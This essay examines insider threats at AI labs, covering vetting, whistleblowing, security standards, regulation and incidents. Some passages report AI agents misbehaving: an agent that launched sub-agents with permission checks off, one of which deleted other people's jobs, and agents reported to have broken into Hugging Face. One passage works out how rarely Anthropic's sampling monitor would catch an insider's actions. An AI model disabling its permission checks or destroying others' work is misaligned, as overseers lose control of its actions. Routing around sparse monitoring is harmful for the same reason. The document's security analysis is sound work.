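Edward Snowden was a systems administrator for a contractor at the US National Security Agency. He had a top-secret clearance, and investigators had re-examined him in 2011. In 2013 he gave journalists many classified documents about the agency's surveillance. Moving files between systems was part of his job, so copying them did not look strange.

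Vetting that checks for debts and foreign contacts can miss people who act on conviction. By his own account, Snowden acted because he thought the surveillance was wrong, a view he formed after he began working in intelligence. Someone at an AI lab could similarly become convinced that a training run is dangerous and decide to stop it.

The NSA responded mainly by changing the administrator's job. Its director announced that sensitive actions would require a second person, and that automation would replace about 90% of the agency's roughly 1,000 administrators. A smaller group is also easier to screen. A test that wrongly flags 2% of honest people would flag about 20 in a group of 1,000, but only 2 in a group of 100.

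Security staff need at least as much scrutiny as administrators. Robert Hanssen worked in counterintelligence at the FBI while spying for Moscow. He searched the bureau's database for his name to find out whether anyone suspected him, and avoided posts that would have required a polygraph. Guards committed 41% of the thefts in one database of insider thefts at guarded non-nuclear sites.

Bunn and Sagan also warn against assuming that insiders act alone. In a survey of nuclear security experts, nobody rated a conspiracy of several insiders as highly credible, yet such groups committed about 10% of the crimes in that database. If AI labs are similar, the 1% chance of an accomplice that we assumed earlier for approvals may be too low.

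### Grievances, outside interests and departures

Many insiders act after something goes wrong at work. In CERT's study of sabotage, 92% of cases followed an event such as a dismissal, a demotion or a dispute with the employer. The ByteDance intern who disrupted colleagues' training jobs was unhappy with how his team shared resources.

Companies can address grievances without identifying who is dangerous. Bunn and Sagan suggest complaint procedures that lead to visible action, recognition for good work and dealing with managers who bully. Confidential counselling may help staff with debts, addiction or a family crisis before someone exploits their trouble. Gardner and colleagues report that misbehaviour by insiders is less common where staff feel that the organisation supports them, though this correlation may arise because well-run companies also have better security. Support still has a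 great advantage over screening because it does no harm to staff who were never going to betray anyone.

Conflict-of-interest rules require staff to declare second jobs, investments and companies they have founded. Someone planning a theft will probably not declare them, and Linwei Ding did not declare his at Google. The rules are still useful because an undeclared company is much easier to prove than an intention to steal, and proving it gives the employer a clear reason to suspend access. A lab could compare the declarations of its most powerful administrators with public company registers, though this check would miss a business held in a relative's name.

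Departures deserve the most attention. CERT recorded dismissal as a source of stress in 375 incidents and resignation in 245. The next most common source, a change of position within the organisation, appeared in 55. Most people who leave take nothing, but departures are few enough for a company to check each one. If 10% of a lab's 5,000 staff left each year, security staff would have about two departures to check per working day, and far fewer if they checked only people with privileged access.

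Verizon recommends reviewing the recent activity of anyone with access to the most sensitive data who resigns or loses their job. It says this simple step "has caught numerous breaches" among the cases it has recorded. The reviewer would look for large downloads, new credentials and unexplained jobs on the cluster.

When someone leaves, the company has to remove their access promptly. For a dismissal, it should do so as the manager breaks the news, because an angry administrator could do a lot of damage in an hour. Resignations are harder, since the person may need to hand over work for weeks. The company can withdraw their privileged access at once and leave them their email and documents. It also has to replace any shared keys, as the Cisco case showed.

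### Discrimination and the loss of foreign-born staff

Many researchers at American AI labs come from abroad, and a US security clearance normally requires citizenship. A lab that required clearances for work on its largest clusters would have to move some of its best people to other jobs, and might lose them to a competitor or another country.

Checks without a citizenship rule can also discriminate, since questions about foreign relatives mostly affect people who have them. Suppose 2,000 of the lab's 5,000 staff were born abroad, and its test wrongly flags 5% of them but only 2% of the others. It would then wrongly flag about 100 foreign-born employees and 60 of the other 3,000. Polygraphs may add their own bias. The National Research Council cites evidence that truthful members of stigmatised groups can react as examiners expect liars to.

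The case of Wen Ho Lee shows how badly suspicion can go wrong. Lee, a Taiwanese-born scientist at the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory, had copied highly classified files. US prosecutors accused him of taking weapons designs to share with China, but never proved it in court. He admitted to one charge of mishandling secrets, and the judge apologised for how the government had treated him.

Supporters of vetting reply that foreign intelligence services choose targets by their family ties, so ignoring those ties would leave employees who have them exposed. Gekker and colleagues want to examine the whole person, including vulnerability to bribery and coercion, under transparent, standard criteria. They accept that overly strict vetting could slow research and drive away talent. Their option of a tailored investigation without a formal clearance would also avoid the citizenship rule.

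This reply is good for a small number of jobs, such as administrators who can access a whole fleet, but much weaker for ordinary researchers, whose quotas already limit what they could take. A lab could also give employees a confidential way to report that relatives abroad are under pressure, so that asking for help doesn't end their careers.

### Privacy and employment law

A private employer has fewer legal powers than a nuclear weapons agency. In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organisations to collect personal data for a stated purpose and to collect no more than they need. Gardner and colleagues point out that this can restrict the use of records that other departments collected for other purposes. A lab could therefore breach the regulation by using sick leave or salary records to score how risky each employee is. American rules vary by state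 and by type of data, so a company with offices in several places may need several versions of its programme.

Gardner and colleagues argue that insider programmes and privacy law conflict less than they seem to, because both aim to prevent the misuse of sensitive information. That is true of customers' data, but this shared aim does little to protect an employee whose messages the security team reads. Gekker and colleagues more plausibly ask governments to give companies clear legal authority and to specify which companies must carry out vetting. Legislation could settle what is legal, but legislators would still have to decide how much of an engineer's private life an employer may examine.

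Companies could reduce the intrusion by monitoring systems more closely than people. A log of every quota change contains no information about anyone's health or family, and it is better evidence of diversion than an unpaid credit card bill.

### Whistleblowing

Software that detects an engineer copying documents for a competitor will also detect one copying evidence of wrongdoing for a regulator. A single leak can also expose both secrets and wrongdoing, as Edward Snowden's did. He broke the law and revealed many secrets that had nothing to do with Americans' privacy, but a US appeals court later found that one of the programmes he exposed, the bulk collection of Americans' phone records, had been illegal. Employees who know that the company watches their files and messages may also decide not to report wrongdoing at all.

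An OpenAI employee who complained to the board about security after a 2023 break-in later lost his job. The company said he had leaked information. He says his complaint played a part, which OpenAI denies.

Silencing staff would be especially harmful when the insider is an executive. Monitoring would then show nothing unusual, so the best hope of discovering a diversion is an engineer who wonders what a project is for. If the executive also controls the monitoring team, they could use it to help find and remove that engineer.

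People who want stricter vetting can answer that a lab can protect both its secrets and its whistleblowers. It could let staff report to the board, a regulator or an outside ombudsman through a channel that the security team can't read, and forbid managers from trying to identify who made a report. Such a channel would also give the lab more reports about ordinary insiders. But staff would have to trust it, which will be hard to achieve at a company that has punished a critic.

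### Resentment that creates new insiders

Screening can cause the disloyalty it is meant to prevent. An engineer who has spent months under suspicion for no reason has a grievance and may still have access. The National Research Council also warned that polygraph programmes may lower morale and discourage people with rare skills from joining or staying.

The lab's test wrongly flags about 100 honest people and catches four or five malicious ones. If clumsy investigations turned one in 20 of those honest people against the company, the test would create about five new malicious insiders, which would cancel out its benefit. If they turned only one in 100, it would create one. Nobody has measured the proportion, but it must depend heavily on how the company treats the people it flags.

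Pointless rules cause resentment as well. Bunn and Sagan quote an estimate by the security researcher Roger Johnston that at least 30% of a large organisation's security rules are useless or harmful. They want organisations to regularly find and abolish such rules. Johnston's figure is a guess from experience, but a lab that removed some old rules when it introduced vetting would probably meet less resistance.

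Gekker and colleagues think that staff will accept vetting if they understand the threats and leaders take part themselves. Vetting would be easier to accept if executives who allocate chips faced the same checks as the administrators who carry out their orders. A lab can also limit the damage from investigations by making its first inquiries discreetly, telling people promptly when it has cleared them, and letting them appeal to someone outside the security team.

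## Published standards and how far companies meet them

Companies choose most of their own controls and vetting, and outsiders can rarely tell whether these are adequate. Researchers and governments have written standards to address this. The standards are designed for insiders of differing capability, and few are enforceable.

### RAND's security levels

The best-known standard is *Securing AI Model Weights*, by the American research organisation RAND (2024). It draws on interviews with 32 experts, including 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies but only two specialists in insider threats. It sets out five security levels, each meant to stop more capable attackers than the level below it.

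Levels 1 and 2 assume an attacker who starts with no access to the company. A company at level 1 should be able to stop an amateur with a few days and $1,000, and one at level 2 a professional with a few weeks and $10,000. Level 3 is the first to cover insiders, along with criminal groups. A company at that level should withstand about ten professionals with several months and $1 million, even if they already have some access. Levels 4 and 5 cover attacks by states, with about 100 people and $10 million at level 4 and 1,000 people and $1 billion at level 5. A state can bribe, threaten or plant employees, so companies at these levels must be prepared for an insider with expert help.

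At level 3, RAND wants companies to run an insider threat programme, keep model weights on a few monitored systems and let fewer people access the weights. Researchers would work through restricted interfaces that let them use a model but not copy it. RAND considers this practical because most work with weights doesn't require full read access.

Research ideas are harder to protect. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), another RAND report, covers the methods and design knowledge that make AI systems better, which an employee can give away in a short conversation or by letting somebody see a screen. The report lists 44 ways to steal such insights and proposes five more security levels, again matched to five grades of attacker. Its main remedy is compartmentalisation, which means giving each person access only to the information their work needs.

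| Level | Attacker that the 2024 levels assume | Staff measures in the 2026 levels |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateur without access | Security basics |
| 2 | Professional without access | Ordinary company controls and need-to-know rules |
| 3 | Criminal group or insider | Formal classification, compartments and insider-risk controls |
| 4 | State, in a routine operation | Intensive vetting, isolated facilities, and limits on remote work, travel and communication |
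| 5 | State, in a top-priority operation | The same kinds of measures, in stricter form |

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that some measures at levels 4 and 5 might need government support and years of preparation. They leave each company to decide which insights deserve that much protection.

Both sets of levels are about theft. RAND's 2024 report explicitly excludes the integrity and availability of models, which a saboteur would attack. It doesn't cover diversion either. An employee who runs a private job on the company's chips doesn't copy anything out of the company, so the company could achieve the aim of any level and still lose the computing time. Some of the measures would still help, because giving fewer people powerful access also reduces the number who can raise a quota.

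### Anthropic's exclusion of sophisticated insiders

Anthropic's security standard for its current models, ASL-3, originally excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", such as an employee working for a capable foreign intelligence service. On May 14, 2025, about a week before Anthropic first applied the standard, it widened the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. In its version history, Anthropic (2026) describes this change as "a minor revision" to a footnote.

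The revision was short but significant. That version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* promises robust controls against "basic" insider risk, meaning risk from people who don't have even temporary access to the systems that process the weights. The standard therefore leaves out sophisticated insiders, the employees who could steal the weights most easily. On a plain reading, these may also include an engineer at a cloud company who can get into the machines holding the weights.

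Anthropic gave two reasons. First, it was concerned that stolen weights would let many people get a model's help with chemical or biological weapons without any safeguards. It thought this was more likely to happen through a jailbreak, a trick that makes a model ignore its safeguards, than through theft by one of the few employees capable of it. Second, it was concerned that AI would sabotage the company's research from within, which doesn't require anyone to steal weights.

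The first reason has a weakness, because having few capable employees makes a leak of the weights less likely but does not limit the harm. Anthropic can usually fix a jailbreak, but it could not withdraw weights that a single employee had posted online, and everyone would then have access to a model without safeguards.

The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since July 8, 2026, no longer lists which attackers each standard covers. Anthropic promises to maintain or improve the ASL-3 protections, so the policy does not bring sophisticated insiders back into scope. Anthropic's August risk report still excluded them, according to a cybersecurity blog's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic added that no frontier developer currently meets the higher bar.

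The new policy has one demanding passage about insiders. It says that once AI can automate or dramatically speed up AI research, developers should be able to argue convincingly that even malicious employees with the greatest possible access could not use AI to do much more catastrophic harm. This would probably require controls on everyone "up to and including the company's CEO". Anthropic said in a securities filing in November 2026 that it had reached this threshold, based on expected progress rather than on what current models have done.

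But the passage is a recommendation for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following alone. To address insider threats itself, Anthropic aims to have the AI-searched record of development by January 2027. In October 2026, it also added goals for the physical security of data centres, because it is building more of its own. It aims to complete "a strong majority" of a longer, unpublished list of security improvements by July 2027. The policy describes such targets as public goals and "not hard commitments".

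The passage about the CEO is also hard to reconcile with the rest of the policy, which lets the CEO and one other officer make the final decision on whether each risk assessment is adequate. The board and a separate trust that helps oversee the company receive the assessment afterwards, and the trust can demand an outside review. That power is a real check, but only if someone on the trust suspects a problem.

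### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

The 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework recommends roughly RAND's level 2 for models that could give serious help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, and levels 3 and 4 for models that could speed up or automate AI research. Level 2 doesn't assume the attacker is an insider, so the framework recommends little protection against staff until a model can speed up AI research. Google already seems to do more than the framework recommends, since the approval and signed-code rules on Borg restrict what staff can do.

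The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires stronger security once a model reaches a "High" level of dangerous capability. A spokesperson said in November 2026 that the company invests heavily in protection against insiders, cybercriminals and nation-states. This aim is broader than Anthropic's, but it doesn't specify which insiders the company could stop, so it is harder for outsiders to hold OpenAI to it than to hold Anthropic to its narrower promise.

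### What is binding

The strongest legal duty is in the European Union, where the AI Act requires companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models to adequately protect the models and their physical infrastructure. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine these companies up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Act leaves "adequately" undefined, and the code of practice gives companies one way to show that they comply. Signing is voluntary, but a company that signs must name insiders among the attackers its security is meant to stop. The code also calls for background checks on employees and contractors who could read or change unreleased weights, or who run the systems that control access to them. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and Microsoft have signed. Meta refused, but it must still comply with the Act and can choose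 another way to show that it does.

California also has a binding law, SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised changes or transfers by "internal or external parties". The law lets each company decide how strong that protection should be.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, published on September 29, 2026, is voluntary. Its signatories are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). They agreed to internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The vice president presented the accord as an alternative to regulation (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). However,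 Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering making it binding.

Reuters reported in December that the companies had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. The accord's effect on insider threats will depend on those standards, because "internal controls" could mean anything from model tests to limits on who may reassign chips.

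Board oversight could be the most useful measure against insider threats from executives, because quota checks won't catch their orders. It would be less effective at Meta, where Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholders' votes and could replace directors who objected.

| Document | Binding? | What it requires or recommends on insiders |
|---|---|---|
| RAND's levels | No | Insider programme from level 3, intensive vetting at the top levels of the 2026 set |
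| Anthropic's policy | No | Maintain protections that leave out sophisticated insiders |
| Google DeepMind's framework | No | RAND's levels 2 to 4, depending on the model |
| OpenAI's framework | No | Stronger security for more capable models |
| EU AI Act | Yes | Adequate protection of the model and its infrastructure |
| EU code of practice | No, but it helps signatories show they obey the Act | Plan for insiders, background checks |
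| SB 53 | Yes, in California | Publish and follow measures to protect weights from internal parties |
| White House accord | No | Unclear until the minimum standards appear |

Published standards only partly cover cloud companies. Of the five hyperscalers that own most of the world's AI computing power, only Google and Meta signed the accord. The EU code applies to companies as providers of models, so it barely covers engineers at a company that rents out chips for other companies' models.

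### Whether any standard covers diversion

None of these documents sets a limit on how much computing power one employee may redirect. The closest legal provision is the AI Act's mention of physical infrastructure, but a duty to protect machines from attack doesn't obviously cover an engineer who uses them for a private experiment. Anthropic's passage about fully trusted insiders would cover a hidden project that could cause a catastrophe, but probably not one meant only to make money.

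General security standards help somewhat. ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security, calls for organisations to screen staff, restrict privileged access and divide conflicting duties between people. In 2024 Anthropic planned an executive council to oversee its security along these lines. Letting one administrator both raise a quota and approve the increase would clearly breach such a standard. But an auditor who checked only whether the two duties were separate would not learn whether the approver reads the requests.

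A standard for diversion would need a numerical threshold. For example, it could require a second approval whenever one person's changes in a month add up to more than 1% of a cluster, which is 1,000 chips on a cluster of 100,000. Adding up the changes would matter as much as the threshold, since an insider could otherwise avoid the second approval by splitting a large diversion into requests for 100 chips each.

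### Staff warnings at OpenAI

Reuters reported in November, in a story AsiaOne published as *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), that OpenAI staff had been warning about security since before the company launched ChatGPT in late 2022. Five people familiar with the matter said that employees had taken their concerns to top managers and the board. The employees had argued that foreign governments, among others, could get at sensitive information fairly easily. Some came to think that management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic than about security.

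Their main example was OpenAI, which kept most of its code in a single repository, so anyone who could open the code could also see the technical details of many projects unrelated to their own work. The repository was so dense that it may have deterred some thieves, but AI agents can now search that much material. OpenAI also kept much of its research documentation on GitHub and in Slack. Under RAND's 2026 standard, a company with such wide access would fall short of level 3, where formal compartments begin.

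OpenAI disputes part of this account. It says that much of its most sensitive work is in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that the shared repository contains neither model weights nor critical details of its models. OpenAI and one of the five sources also said that the company has restricted access to sensitive work. The sources may have been describing different years, since access could have been wide in the past and be tighter now.

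One source said that in August Thibault Sottiaux, a senior executive, moved a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers to work on its security infrastructure. A move of that size suggests that OpenAI thought its security was inadequate. But it came just after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, so it may have been a response more to that attack than to staff's earlier complaints about the risk from human insiders.

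Most of the published complaints come from anonymous sources, some of whom may have left their employers on bad terms. The complaints concern access to information, and none is about quotas, the scheduler or who can stop a job.

### Lapses that Anthropic disclosed

Anthropic's August risk report describes an incident more closely related to the control of computing power. According to the blog's summary, an employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Because of old instructions, the agent started other agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Nobody was monitoring the agents, and the company found out only because the jobs were gone.

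Anthropic thinks the agent was trying to delete only its own jobs, but has no record to confirm this. The employee apparently meant no harm. Even so, one person's ordinary access was enough to destroy other people's work on a sensitive cluster, and a malicious employee could have given the agent the same task on purpose. Anthropic says new controls would very likely have blocked the agents, though its monitoring still doesn't cover all staff or all use of its sensitive clusters.

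The report also gives figures, of a kind rarely published, for how much of Anthropic's internal AI use is checked. One monitor checks a sample of requests and the model's answers. It covers 25% of the consequential actions that agents take through common coding tools, but only 0.2% of other internal traffic in which a model uses tools. If an insider took ten harmful actions through the common tools, the monitor would have a 94% chance (1 − 0.75^10) of checking at least one. If the insider used a less common route, the chance would be 2%, and would reach 50% only after about 350 actions.

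The monitor would then have to recognise the action as harmful. About 50 cases a week go to a person for review. A researcher from METR spent three weeks attacking the monitoring system and found several new weaknesses, only some of which Anthropic has fixed.

Companies that publish less may have found problems and kept them private, so it would be unfair to conclude from these disclosures that Anthropic is more careless than they are.

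### Contractors and Mythos Preview

In April 2026, unauthorised users gained access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic had withheld from general release. SiliconANGLE (2026), summarising a Bloomberg story, reported that members of an online forum got in with the credentials of one member, who worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models. They used details from a data breach at Mercor, a recruiting and training start-up, to help work out where to find the model. The group used the model regularly, though reportedly not for hacking. Anthropic said it had no sign that the activity had gone beyond the contractor's systems.

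Anthropic's August risk report describes what may be the same incident, but gives a different means of access. According to the report, as summarised in The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, a few contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw to get an API key, a code that lets a program send requests to a model. They had access to several models for some weeks, and to Mythos Preview for about two weeks. Anthropic learned of it from an outside tip, cut off access within 90 minutes and fixed the flaw the same day. It says nobody took model weights or customer data.

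Both accounts involve at least one insider at a supplier. The contractors also diverted some computing power, because their unapproved requests ran on Anthropic's chips. The amount must have been tiny, since a few people typing requests use very few chips.

Anthropic fixed the flaw quickly once it knew, but it didn't discover the misuse itself. The suppliers, not Anthropic, had vetted these workers, and about 50,000 people did similar work for Anthropic over the preceding year. If one in 1,000 of them were malicious, that would be 50 people. Most could only chat with a model, which is the best reason not to worry about them too much, but the flaw gave a few of them more access than that.

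### The record on stolen weights

The International AI Safety Report, a review by experts from many countries, found no publicly confirmed theft of a closed model's weights as of December 2025. The main incidents at the two labs since then don't change that, because Anthropic says nobody took weights in the Mythos Preview case and OpenAI has reported no sign that the engineer in the recording case took any.

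RAND's 2024 report does, however, list one clear leak of a leading model's weights and a second that is debatable. In 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and someone soon posted it online. In early 2024 the French company Mistral confirmed that a customer's employee had leaked an older model. Whether these were thefts of closed weights depends partly on the definition, because both companies had already given the files to outsiders. In both cases the most likely source was someone with authorised access rather than a hacker.

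If someone copied model weights and kept quiet, the theft might never become public. In 2024 Anthropic planned to plant fake weights as bait. This is one of the few ways to catch such a thief, because nobody has a good reason to copy the fake weights. Anthropic has not published any results.

### Speed or security

Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2026, wrote on X that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security" while competition is so intense. DePue was describing the leaders' priorities, but there is a serious argument for them. Anthropic makes a version of it in its policy, about safety measures in general, arguing that if careful developers stop to protect themselves while others carry on, the least careful ones set the pace.

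Security can also be worthwhile because it protects a lab's lead. Suppose a lab is six months ahead of its rivals and strict security slows its work by 10%, or 1.2 months of progress a year. If a theft would wipe out the whole lead, the security is worthwhile only if it cuts the yearly chance of such a theft by more than 20 percentage points. A company that considered only its own lead might well decide against strict security.

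The public would also bear much of the harm from stolen weights, and a company leaves that harm out when it decides whether stronger security is worthwhile. This is a good argument for common rules, which would slow every lab by a similar amount. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay that urges companies to strengthen their security now, reports no sign that the US government will compel them to do so and argues that they have strong incentives to do little. It also acknowledges that proposals that ignore costs will only lead to more inaction.

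The case for speed is much weaker against security measures that delay few people. Requiring a second approval before someone moves 1,000 chips is one such measure, whereas isolated networks and strict compartments affect almost every researcher. Even companies that want to improve security have to choose what to do first. According to Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026), the company postponed its study of isolated systems by more than four months in 2026 so that staff could work on ordinary improvements first. That was probably the right order for stopping insiders from taking chips.

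### What outsiders cannot check

In its August report, Anthropic lists ten controls on model weights but withholds its caveats on six of them, and readers cannot tell which six. It also withholds the known ways to switch off its monitoring, which is sensible because publishing them would help the people it wants to catch. But these omissions leave the public unable to tell how well most of the controls work. OpenAI's separate repositories are just as hard to judge from outside.

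Anthropic's policy requires an outside review, with access to nearly everything, when a risk report covers a model past the threshold for automated research and withholds important information. Its next report is due by mid-February 2027. It isn't clear whether that report will need an outside review, because Anthropic based its November announcement on future models. A separate review, about once a year, checks whether Anthropic followed its procedures but not whether they worked.

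Staff are the other check on a company's risk report. Until July 2026, Anthropic's policy required the company to show the full report to all employees with regular clearance. The minimum is now 200 employees, because the company is growing and some of the contents are sensitive. RAND recommends this kind of compartmentalisation to protect against insiders, but it also leaves fewer people who could notice that the report is wrong.

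Even a thorough review might miss diversion, because these reports are about catastrophes and a private job on 1,000 chips would rarely look like one. To learn how much computing power one employee could take, a reviewer would have to ask for the list of people who can change quotas, a sample of past quota increases and the reasons that approvers accepted.
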